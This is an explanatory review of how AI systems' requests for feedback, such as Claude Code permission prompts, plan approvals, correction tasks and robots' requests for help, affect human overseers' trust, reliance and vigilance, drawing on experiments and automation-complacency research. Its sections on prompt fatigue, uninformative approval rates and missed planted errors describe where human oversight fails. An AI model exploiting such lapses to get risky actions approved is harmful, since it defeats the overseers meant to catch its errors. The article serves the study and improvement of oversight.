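# How an AI system's requests for feedback affect its overseers' trust and vigilance

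## What is a request for feedback, and how are trust and vigilance measured?

AI systems that do work for people usually pause at certain points to ask a person for information, approval, correction or help. Each of these pauses is a request for feedback, and the person who answers is the overseer. An overseer is anyone who can approve, correct or stop the system, from a professional supervisor in a control room to an ordinary user at a laptop. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of high-risk AI. Whether that oversight happens often depends on what the overseer does when the system requests feedback. The requests may also change the overseer, since each one interrupts her and gives her a little evidence about how capable the system is and how much it needs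 her. Whether this makes her more or less careful is an empirical question.

### One session, several kinds of request

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add discount codes to an online shop. The agent reads the existing code, then stops to ask whether a discount should apply before or after tax. This is a clarifying question, which a system asks to find out what the person wants before it answers or acts. Claude Code can ask up to four such questions at once, each with two to four ready-made options, and the work stays paused until the programmer replies. Only she knows the answer, and she doesn't have to check anything to give it.

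Next the agent presents a plan to add a database table, change six files and write some tests. It asks for plan approval, in which the person accepts, changes or rejects a proposed series of actions. Anthropic gives users three main replies. The programmer can approve the plan and let the agent work without routine interruptions, approve it but review each edit as it comes, or keep planning and say what should change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Her answer therefore also determines how often the agent will ask her things for the rest of the afternoon.

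She chooses to look at each edit. The system then sends her permission prompts, each for one specific action that she can approve or refuse, such as editing a file, running tests or downloading a package. In the thirty-first, the system asks to run a change on the shop's live database instead of the test copy, and the prompt looks much like the thirty before it.

As of late 2026, Claude Code normally starts interactive sessions in "auto mode", where a second model, rather than the programmer, reviews the agent's actions. To review actions through a steady stream of permission prompts, a programmer would have to choose what Anthropic calls Manual mode.

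An agent can also use a checkpoint, where it stops partway through a long job, say after the database work and before the checkout page, and asks the person to review its work so far. The person can open, run and try to break work that already exists, whereas a permission prompt concerns something that has not happened yet.

Robots make a different kind of request, a request for help, when they cannot finish a step and need a person to supply the missing action or information. For example, a delivery robot with no arms might ask a passer-by to press a lift button. The request reveals a limit of the robot, usually one that people nearby can see.

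Learning systems ask for labels or corrections. In active learning, a standard technique, the model picks the examples whose labels are likely to teach it most and asks a person to label them. A system can also show a person its output and ask them to correct it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, built a simulated face detector and had participants delete boxes that did not contain a face and draw boxes around faces it had missed. A person who corrects output this way has to handle the system's mistakes one at a time, which a clarifying question never requires.

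### Trust, reliance and vigilance

By prompt thirty-one, the programmer has probably formed a view of the agent. Trust is her belief that the agent will do well what she relies on it to do. Reliance is acting on that belief, such as by accepting an edit unchanged. Vigilance is her sustained readiness to notice errors and act on them, and it can be observed in what she inspects and which errors she catches.

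People often use trust and reliance interchangeably, and researchers once did too. The most influential attempt to distinguish them is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of work on autopilots, ship navigation, factory control and other systems. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape the attitude, which in turn shapes an intention to act. (Trust questionnaires mostly consist of statements of belief, so the gap between belief and attitude is small in measurement.) They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A programmer may also doubt an agent but still press "yes" because the release is due at five.

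Vigilance can vary independently of both. Lee and See cite an older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire measuring people's general tendency towards complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have expected the low scorers to detect more. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

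In a newer study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes returned code with a silent defect, a fault that the supplied checks did not reveal. In one task, the agent's billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Across 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome, the programmers fixed the defect in 28 and missed it in 43. In 34 of those 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

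Most of the people who missed the defects had looked for problems. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmer did something beyond the compulsory check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. These extra checks produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those the programmer looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant.

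After three tasks, halfway through the session, the programmers saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Their mean confidence barely changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after), and neither did the share of tasks with some extra checking (92%, then 91%). Confidence in finished code is not quite the same as trust in the agent that wrote it, and some of the improvement may be due to practice. Even so, neither a confidence rating nor a count of checks would have shown the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore keep three measures separate: perceived oversight (what people think they did), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault).

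### When trust fits the system

Trust is best when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much trust differs between good and bad systems, so a person who trusts an excellent agent barely more than a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. Our programmer would show high specificity if she approved the agent's test files with little checking but read every line that touched the live database.

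In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways people's dealings with automation go wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or decide badly. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Automation complacency, the decline in monitoring when a machine has usually worked well, can lead to misuse. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Abuse is the automation of a job by designers and managers without regard for what is left for the humans to do.

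They argue that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often happen because the designer ignored how rare the real danger is. A permission prompt resembles an alarm. If one action in a hundred is dangerous and the agent asks about all hundred, 99 of its requests are false alarms for the overseer.

### Four ways of measuring

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. Honeycutt and colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with three statements from an older set, which said that the system performs reliably, that its outputs match those of a highly competent person, and that it is easy to follow what the system does. They also asked people to estimate the system's accuracy, an indirect measure of trust that can be compared with the true accuracy. Questionnaires are cheap and do measure trust, but they are poor evidence about vigilance.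 In a discussion of workplace tests in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) observe that knowing that language models make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure.

Acceptance rates measure reliance. The simplest version is how often people accept the system's advice. A better one separates cases where the system was right from cases where it was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also counts only cases in which the person had first reached a different answer, which is sensible because someone who had already reached the correct answer alone did not rely on the system for it.

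Review time is a rough sign of vigilance. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that gap must be time spent repairing the fault, so it probably overstates the difference in checking. A long pause before pressing "approve" might also mean that the reviewer was reading closely or was on the phone. Programmers went without typing for a larger share of the time on successful tasks (62% against 43%), which fits the idea that careful review often involves little visible activity. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable markers.

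The fourth method is the planted-error test, in which the researcher inserts a known fault and records whether the overseer catches it. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs or dangerous actions that the overseer rejects. The silent defects above are one example of this method. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger one, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding sessions. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Approving the prompt did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed.

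This is the best of the four methods for measuring vigilance, because the experimenter knows the right answer. But the catch rate depends heavily on which errors the experimenter picks. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Participants may also realize they are being tested. One of those programmers, after learning that a solution had failed, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

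### Telling good from bad, and being willing to object

A catch rate alone is a flawed measure because an overseer who refuses everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, deals with this by counting false alarms as well as catches. Langer and colleagues propose using it to study human oversight of AI, and Peh and colleagues use it to score how well people check an AI's work.

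Treat a dangerous or faulty request as the signal. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad requests that the overseer refuses, so it is the catch rate under another name. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of good requests that she refuses. (Some studies of advice-taking, *Beyond AI advice* among them, define a hit the other way round, as accepting advice that is correct, so it pays to check before comparing numbers.) From these two rates come two quantities, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives in their standard form:

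d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 3% becomes about −1.9. The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures the overseer's ability to tell bad requests from good ones. When d′ is zero, she refuses both at the same rate, so she does no better than chance. The second, c, is her threshold for objecting. She needs a lot of evidence to refuse a request when c is positive and refuses readily when it is negative.

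Sensitivity (d′) and the threshold for refusing (c) can change separately. An overseer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 refuses 84% of bad requests and 16% of good ones. If she grows tired of holding things up and her threshold rises to 1 while her d′ stays at 2, she refuses only 50% of the bad requests and about 2% of the good ones. A system's requests could in principle make her less able to see problems or more reluctant to refuse. Clearer information in the prompt might help with the first effect, but it would help much less with the second, where she has already partly noticed the problem and approves anyway.

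### Why an approval rate says little

Companies that run coding agents can easily count how often users approve the agents' requests, but a high approval rate doesn't prove either that users are ignoring the prompts or that the agent is behaving well.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and two reviewers each refuse 30. The first refuses all 10 dangerous requests and, out of caution, 20 safe ones. The second refuses 30 at random without reading any.

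| | Perfect at spotting danger | Refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests refused, of 10 | 10 | 0.3 on average |
| Safe requests refused, of 990 | 20 | 29.7 on average |
| Hit rate | 100% | 3% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 3% |
| d′ | about 3.7 | 0 |
| c | about 0.2 | about 1.9 |

(A hit rate of exactly 100% would make d′ infinite. The figures for the first reviewer use a common correction, which adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total.)

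About three times in four, the random reviewer will let all 10 dangerous requests through, yet her approval rate is identical to that of the colleague who stopped every one. A higher approval rate would not be a worse sign either, since a flawless reviewer, who refused only the 10 dangerous requests, would approve 99%. The approval rate does limit how many dangerous requests a reviewer can have stopped, because someone who refuses only five requests cannot have stopped more than five of the 10. But that limit is only useful if you know how many dangerous requests there were, and in ordinary use nobody knows that.

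The 97% figure comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code users approve that share of permission prompts. This rate is informative about vigilance only alongside the results of a planted-error test. Anthropic ran such a test, but its published account gives the testers' hit rate and not how often they refused safe prompts. Readers therefore can't calculate d′ or c from it, or tell whether the testers who approved the dangerous command missed it or noticed it and approved it anyway.

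### Frequency, timing and form

Requests for feedback differ in frequency, timing and form. The discount-code session varied all three at once. The plan arrived once, before any editing, as a document the programmer could rewrite. The permission prompts arrived by the dozen, during the work, as yes-or-no questions. If she reads plans more carefully than prompts, the cause could be the frequency, the timing or the form, or that a larger share of the plans needed careful reading. Separating these causes requires an experiment that changes one and holds the others constant.

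## Does being asked for help or correction raise or lower trust?

A 2020 face-detector experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues comes fairly close to testing this. They varied whether people had to correct the system and held its total number of mistakes constant. Research on human teams had found that people trust a leader more when the leader takes their input seriously, and less when the leader collects it and then ignores it. The researchers therefore predicted that people would gain trust in a detector that improved after they corrected it and lose trust in one that didn't.

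The 153 participants, all online workers in the United States, reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had placed the simulated detector's boxes by hand. Everyone saw exactly 18 photographs with a mistake, but the timing of the mistakes varied. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. All participants judged whether the boxes in each photograph were right or wrong. About half also had to fix the wrong ones, and the researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

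The people who made corrections trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, regardless of how its accuracy changed. The effect was modest. Correcting accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust scores and 3.5% of the variation in errors in estimated accuracy. People could tell when the detector was getting better, and correctors who saw it improve agreed more strongly that it used their input properly than correctors whose detector stayed the same. But improvement did not detectably narrow the trust gap, and trust did not differ significantly between detectors that finished at 90% accuracy and those that finished at 70%.

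### Correcting or waiting?

The two groups differed in more than whether they corrected the system. The correctors believed that the system was learning from them, and only they sat through a 45-second pause between rounds while it supposedly updated itself. Either the belief or the wait could have affected their trust, separately from the act of correcting.

Honeycutt and colleagues attributed the result to memory. Approving a correct photograph was quick, but fixing a wrong one meant deleting and redrawing boxes. People therefore spent more time and effort on the mistakes and may have remembered them better than the successes. The researchers also acknowledged that people might simply have found making corrections annoying.

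Six years later, the same team tried to separate these possibilities in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They used the same face-detection task, with accuracy fixed at 80% in every round. Some of the 107 participants only judged the photographs, and others also made corrections. Within each group, some were told that the system was learning from them and sat through the pauses, while the rest were told that their answers would go to the researchers afterwards.

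The update message and its pauses made no detectable difference to trust or to estimates of accuracy, so waiting is unlikely to explain the drop in trust. It can't be ruled out, though, because the message and the pause always came together, and participants' pleasure at being listened to could have offset their annoyance at the delay.

Correcting mattered a little more. People who made corrections were more likely to think that the detector had got worse over the session, although it hadn't changed. They also gave lower estimates of its accuracy, but that difference just missed statistical significance. Trust did not differ significantly. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that correcting lowered trust when answers were objectively right or wrong. The 2020 experiment supports that statement, but the enlarged one does not.

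The enlarged experiment is not a fresh replication either, because two of its four groups consist of data from 2020. However, it was small. By a rough calculation, if the true effect is as large as it looked in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would miss it about one time in three. The claim that correcting a system lowers trust in it therefore rests mostly on one experiment, which nobody has refuted but which the researchers who ran it have not managed to reproduce.

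The evidence for the memory explanation is indirect. The act of correcting seemed to matter, but what people were told happened to their corrections did not. Both the memory explanation and the nuisance explanation predict this result. A recall test at the end, asking people which photographs the detector had got wrong, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but neither experiment included one.

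### When the answer is partly a matter of opinion

The other two experiments of 2026 used text instead of faces. A simple classifier labelled textbook snippets as history or computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. It was right 80% of the time. One group of participants reviewed its output without giving feedback. Another group corrected its decisions and rated the words it listed, and a third also edited the list to match their own judgement. The researchers ran the experiment first with 144 online workers and then with 94 students, shuffling the order of the snippets the second time.

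Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either run. Although the text classifier did not change, participants in every group, including those who gave no feedback, thought it was improving as they went along. In the face task, people had on average thought the detector was getting worse, though it had not changed either.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of feedback people gave. Whether a picture contains a face has a right answer, so a person who corrects the detector is fixing its mistakes. Choosing the five words that best reveal a paragraph's subject is more a matter of opinion, and editing that list brings the system's choices closer to the person's own. This explanation would fit earlier studies in which people liked systems better when they could adjust them to their preferences.

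The idea is plausible, but these experiments support it only weakly. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity on its own. The text task also came with explanations, which the face task lacked. Participants in the text task could revise the words whether or not the classifier had got the subject right, so the extra work wasn't concentrated on its mistakes. The memory explanation would therefore also predict no loss of trust in that task, even if subjectivity played no role. More fundamentally, trust did not fall significantly in either task in the 2026 experiments, so the tasks differ in their effect on trust only if the 2020 result is included.

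A cleaner test would use the same photographs but give two groups different tasks. One group could correct the boxes around faces, while the other corrected the system's choice of the most striking face in a crowd.

### A case where feedback raised trust

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reported the opposite result with a system about as accurate as the face detector. Participants imagined they had to sort their boss's email and were deciding whether a classifier was worth using. The classifier labelled 20 emails as about hockey or baseball. About 180 people in one experiment saw a weak model that got 15 right, and 180 people in a second experiment saw a strong model that got 18 right.

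A third of the participants could not give the model feedback. Another third confirmed or corrected each label, and the rest supplied three words per email that the model should look for. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had most influenced the model.

Both kinds of feedback raised trust in the weak model compared with having no chance to give feedback. Explanations lowered trust, apparently because the highlighted words showed how poor the model's reasoning was. People who supplied words trusted the weak model more than people who gave no feedback did, even though they rated it as less able to tell hockey from baseball.

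That combination makes sense if participants were judging the model as they expected it to be after learning from feedback. The researchers had told them that their feedback would go into the model after the twentieth email. When asked about an email the model had earlier got wrong, 82% of those who had given feedback thought it would now get it right. So did 53% of those who had given none, some of whom believed that such programs improve with use. The trust question was also about the future, since it was whether people "would trust this model" with the boss's email. Honeycutt and colleagues had asked whether the system "performs reliably". A person can reasonably say no to that and still expect to trust the system once it has learned from their feedback.

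With the strong model, feedback had no clear effect on trust overall. The only statistically significant pairwise difference was that people who supplied words without seeing any explanation trusted the model less than people who had neither feedback nor explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback without understanding why the system needs it. Consistent with this, when they later applied the participants' feedback to the models, it raised the weak model's accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2% on average, but the strong model's only from 94.4% to 95.8%. The participants couldn't have known these figures, but they could see that the weak model made many mistakes, while the strong one kept asking for three words per email even though it was nearly always right.

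### Robots that ask for help

People who help a stuck robot usually see the result at once, unlike people who coach a classifier. The clearest evidence that a request for help can raise trust comes from children. In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 played a treasure-hunting game on a tablet with a small talking robot, taking turns to pick squares that might hide gold. Twice during the game the robot lost its camera, and twice it did not know which square to pick. Each time, it told the child about the problem. It then asked half the children for help and told the other half that it would guess.

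Afterwards the children answered questions about the robot's honesty and trustworthiness, which the researchers scored from 0 to 3. The robot that asked for help averaged 2.72 and the one that guessed 2.43. In some versions the robot said that the problem made it scared or stressed. This made no significant difference to trust, but it affected how close the children felt to the robot. Among the emotional robots, the one that asked for help scored 2.56 for closeness and the one that guessed 2.06, the lowest of the four versions. Flanagan and colleagues compare the emotional robot that guessed to a person who constantly complains but never asks for support.

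Both robots had admitted the same fault, and one of them then chose squares with its camera off. Children may have trusted the asking robot more because it asked, or trusted the other one less because it guessed. No robot in the experiment worked properly throughout, and none hid its problems, so the experiment shows only that asking led to more trust than openly guessing. That is still useful, since guessing is often the real alternative. For example, a coding agent that doesn't know whether a discount applies before or after tax has to either ask or guess.

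Results with adults are less positive. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) showed 364 people a 90-second video of a wheeled robot guiding a visitor around a building. The robot cannot press lift buttons, so in every version it asked the visitor to press them. In some versions it also gave its limitation as the reason ("I can't quite reach the buttons"), and in some it stated its goal of reaching the robotics laboratory.

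Viewers liked the robot considerably more when it stated its limitation, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They were also somewhat more willing to use it (4.57 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale), and the extra liking statistically accounted for this difference. But stating the limitation changed neither cognitive trust (the belief that someone is capable) nor affective trust (the belief that they are well-meaning). This is perhaps unsurprising, since viewers can see that the robot has no way to reach the buttons.

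Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch (2024), in *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, compared three ways for a robot to ask for help. In virtual reality, 24 people met a delivery robot that needed them to step aside, press a traffic-light button or push it free. The robot either spoke its request, showed a sad face or projected a game onto the pavement, such as one in which pushing the stuck robot sent Pac-Man chasing after ghosts. People helped in 209 of the 216 encounters, so the strategies differed mainly in the impression they left.

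The playful robot earned more cognitive trust than either of the others. Some participants thought it had foreseen the difficulty and come prepared. Participants saw the sad robot as less competent than the other two, and one compared it to a baby that couldn't be trusted to do a lot of things. Three felt manipulated by its sad face. Yu and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid making robots look helpless. They also write that the sad face decreased cognitive trust, but the sad robot did not score significantly lower than the robot that made a spoken request. Since the robot asked for help every time, the experiment can't show whether asking lowered trust.

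*When a Robot Asks for Help* (Dreßler, Spilski and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a healthcare robot's request for help affects how trustworthy people find it, and whether they intend to use it, by changing its apparent competence or its social presence, roughly the sense of being with another social being. The results supported only the competence explanation, for both patients and caregivers. This counts against the idea that asking for help works mainly by making a robot feel like company, at least in medical settings.

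Still, a robot's warmth can affect how competent people think it is. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had students search a 30-metre-square outdoor area for cubes with the help of a robotic dog. Some dogs were good at finding the right cubes and others were bad. Some followed the student around, did a happy dance at each success and hung their heads at each failure, while others kept their distance. An attentive dog that searched badly earned about as much cognitive trust as a competent one, but a bad searcher that ignored its partner earned much less. The dogs didn't ask for help, so this isn't direct evidence about requests. It does show that friendly behaviour can raise people's belief in a robot's ability, even though it isn't evidence of that ability.

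### Asking for advice between people

Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) argue in *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* that asking for advice makes people look more competent, though many avoid it for fear of looking incompetent. In one of their experiments, summarised in Florida Tech's *Seek Advice!*, 170 people did a brainteaser and believed they had an anonymous partner elsewhere in the room. Afterwards, some received the message "I hope it went well. Do you have any advice?" and others received only the first sentence. Those asked for advice rated their partner as more competent. They also said they would be more likely to go to that partner for advice on a similar task, as one of the researchers recounts in Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*.

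The researchers suggest that flattery explains the effect. Being asked for advice makes the adviser feel clever, and the adviser concludes that the person asking must also be clever to have recognized it.

Asking for advice makes the asker seem more competent only under certain conditions. In an interview with Entrepreneur, Brooks said that the benefit appears when the task is difficult and the adviser sees herself as an expert, at least relative to the asker. Asking about easy things did not lower ratings of competence. However, advisers thought less of people who asked them about topics they knew nothing about, according to Government Executive (2015).

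It is unclear whether the effect would carry over to machines. In a sense a machine has already produced it, because the partner was a computer simulation, as Florida Tech notes, but the participants thought they were dealing with a person. If the effect comes from flattery, there is some reason to doubt that it would survive once people knew they were dealing with a machine. A coding agent's request may be less flattering than a colleague's because the agent asks whoever is at the keyboard, while the colleague has chosen you. But people enjoy flattery even when it is insincere, so this may be only a weak reason for doubt.

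The limits of the effect may be more useful to a designer than the effect itself. Our programmer knows her shop's tax rules, so asking her about them treats her as an expert. Asking her to choose between two database libraries she had never heard of would not, and people who asked others for advice outside their knowledge were judged less favorably. Drawing a box around an obvious face doesn't make anyone feel like an expert either. On this account, the people who made corrections in Honeycutt and colleagues' study did a lot of work without being treated as experts.

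### Four explanations and what they can cover

The results so far look contradictory when one lists them by whether trust went up or down. Setting them beside their comparison conditions helps.

| Study | Compared with | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Judging the same photographs without fixing them | Lower |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, faces | Judging the same photographs without fixing them | No significant change |
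| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, text | Reviewing output without giving the system feedback | No significant change |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | No chance to give feedback | Higher |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | No feedback and no explanation | Lower, if the system asked for words and explained nothing |
| Flanagan and colleagues | Admitting the same fault and guessing | Higher |
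| Cameron and colleagues, 2016 | Asking without giving a limitation as the reason | No significant change |
| Yu and colleagues | Other ways of asking for help | Higher cognitive trust for the playful request |

Error salience is the idea that people remember a system's mistakes better when they correct them. It applies when most of the work of giving feedback goes into the system's errors, as it did in the face task. In the email task, people supplied words for emails the model got right as well as those it got wrong, so error salience doesn't apply, and trust in the weak model rose. Error salience is the best explanation of the 2020 result, but it does little to explain the result with the children, who weren't correcting anything.

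People may also infer incompetence from a request, which is reasonable because a system that could manage alone wouldn't need to ask. How much they should infer depends on what they already knew. They learn nothing new about a guide robot's competence when it says it can't reach a lift button, or about a weak classifier's when it asks for help after getting five emails out of 20 wrong. But if a classifier that seems nearly perfect asks for detailed coaching, the request might reveal a weakness they hadn't seen. This explanation fits both halves of Smith-Renner and colleagues' results and the lack of any change in trust for the guide robot, but it was devised after the fact, and none of these researchers set out to test it.

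Asking for help can affect warmth differently from perceived competence, because a person who admits a weakness can seem honest and likeable as well as weak. The children's trust score came from questions about honesty and trustworthiness, while Honeycutt and colleagues' three statements are mostly about performance, so a robot could easily score higher on the first measure and lower on the second. Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, found a similar split among 326 people who judged a guide robot that had made a mistake. A robot that named its error and said how it would fix it seemed more capable than one that only apologised, but people liked the apologetic robot more, and only the apology made them keener to use it. Cameron and colleagues argue that researchers and participants often mean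 different things by "trust", and that this causes much of the confusion in the field.

The last possible explanation is that people find it satisfying to have a say. Participants in both email experiments felt strongly that they should be able to give feedback, and with the weak model, being able to do so raised trust and reduced frustration. But the experiments best placed to support this explanation gave it little support. In 2020, people who corrected the detector did not regain trust in it when they saw it improve, and in 2026, believing that it was learning from them made no difference.

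Differences in the kind of trust measured and the comparison used can explain most of the disagreement between the children's robot study and the face detector study. Age might also matter. The trust effect did not vary reliably between ages 6 and 10, but the children's study included no adults, and the adults in the guide robot study were judging a video of someone else being asked. An experiment that gave adults and children the same faulty robot, and included a version that worked properly and never asked, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

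These studies provide little evidence about vigilance because the researchers asked people what they thought of a system but did not report whether its requests made anyone better or worse at catching its next mistake. The people who corrected the system trusted it less, which might have made them more watchful, but drawing boxes might also have taken up too much of their attention.

The results for the 2020 face detector and the weak email classifier are the hardest to reconcile. Both experiments used experienced online workers, and both systems were wrong on a fifth to a quarter of items. The distinction between fact and opinion doesn't explain the difference, because whether an email is about hockey or baseball is a matter of fact, and correcting that label was enough by itself to raise trust. Part of the explanation may be that drawing boxes is more work than correcting a label. The email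 participants also never saw the model after its supposed update, so it had no chance to disappoint them, whereas people who corrected the face detector went on to see more mistakes. Disappointment can't fully explain the results, though, because people who corrected the detector didn't regain trust in it even when it improved to 90%.

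## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

The trust experiments rarely recorded whether people caught a system's next mistake. Researchers who study aircraft automation have measured this since the early 1990s, mostly with machines that never request input from their operators. They found that people who supervise a fairly reliable machine while doing other work miss many of its failures. This is called automation complacency, though researchers disagree about what causes it and whether the name is fair.

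### Watching the gauges

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and watched four gauges for readings that drifted out of range. A computer also monitored the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred at unpredictable moments in each ten-minute period. When the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the fault and press the right key.

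For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of the group, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For another group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The computer caught about 72% of faults overall in each group, so the groups differed only in how steady its reliability was.

From the second block on, people with the unsteady computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they were catching over 80%, while the detection rate of people with the steady computer stayed low. The researchers switched the automatic monitoring off for the last 20 minutes. The people used to the steady computer improved, but didn't reach the level of those used to the unsteady one.

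Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference based on the work of psychologist Ellen Langer. She argued that people often settle on a view of something when they first meet it, and stop revising that view if it keeps appearing in the same form.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap took about 20 minutes to appear. They also reported that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. People could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks.

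In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. They concluded that experts are also prone to automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook something because the aid did not flag it. Neither training nor instructions prevent this bias.

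Practice alone would fail because more time with a machine that mostly works gives people more reason to pay attention to other things. Practice that includes the machine's failures may help. The people with the unsteady computer improved over the session, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved once they had seen which of their solutions had failed.

### Fading attention, rare faults and sensible neglect

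People often use "complacency" to mean several different things, one of which is the fading of attention over time. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally took a double step. Within the first half-hour, they began to miss more of the double steps. They had no machine to trust and no other task to do, so boredom or fatigue was enough to cause misses. But boredom or fatigue is a poor explanation for the cockpit result, because the people with the unsteady computer sat at the same screen for just as long and their detection improved.

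People can also miss faults because they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images, a bit like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, the same group traced most of this increase to a higher threshold for reporting a target (the quantity c in signal detection theory), meaning that people needed more evidence to report a target when targets were rare. Much less of the increase came from a loss of sensitivity.

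The cockpit experiment found no sign of this. People who had seven failures in each block did not do significantly better than people who had two. But the experiment split 24 people across four schedules, so it could easily have missed a real difference, and two failures in ten minutes is not very rare. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit performance with automation that works 99% of the time or more. A good coding agent doing routine edits may be closer to that figure than to 87.5%.

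The most charitable explanation is that people reasonably decide to spend their effort on other tasks. The 1993 comparison is the best evidence that they do shift their effort, since people caught the failures when they had nothing else to do. Whether the decision is reasonable depends on how much time checking takes from the other tasks. The more reliable computer failed to correct two faults in each ten-minute block, and each lasted ten seconds. To be certain of seeing both, a person would have to check the gauges every ten seconds, or 60 times per block. Someone who checked half as often would catch about half the faults and have much more time for the joystick and the fuel.

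Checking the gauges less might well be the better choice, especially given the instructions. The researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel management because the computer would handle the gauges, but also to supervise the computer and deal with any fault it missed. A participant who took the first instruction seriously would look complacent in the results.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000. They argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks a display exactly as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look and then show that real operators look less often. The definition NASA used to classify aviation incidents, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, is somewhat circular because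 it describes complacency as "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

Moray and Inagaki are right about what a catch rate can prove, but the 1992 results give some reason to doubt that all the misses came from good judgement. The people who caught more failures did no worse at tracking or fuel management, so their extra vigilance had no measured downside, though it may have taken effort, which the researchers did not report. And a sensible operator would look at the gauges more often when there were seven failures to catch than when there were two. If people did so, it didn't show in their detection rates.

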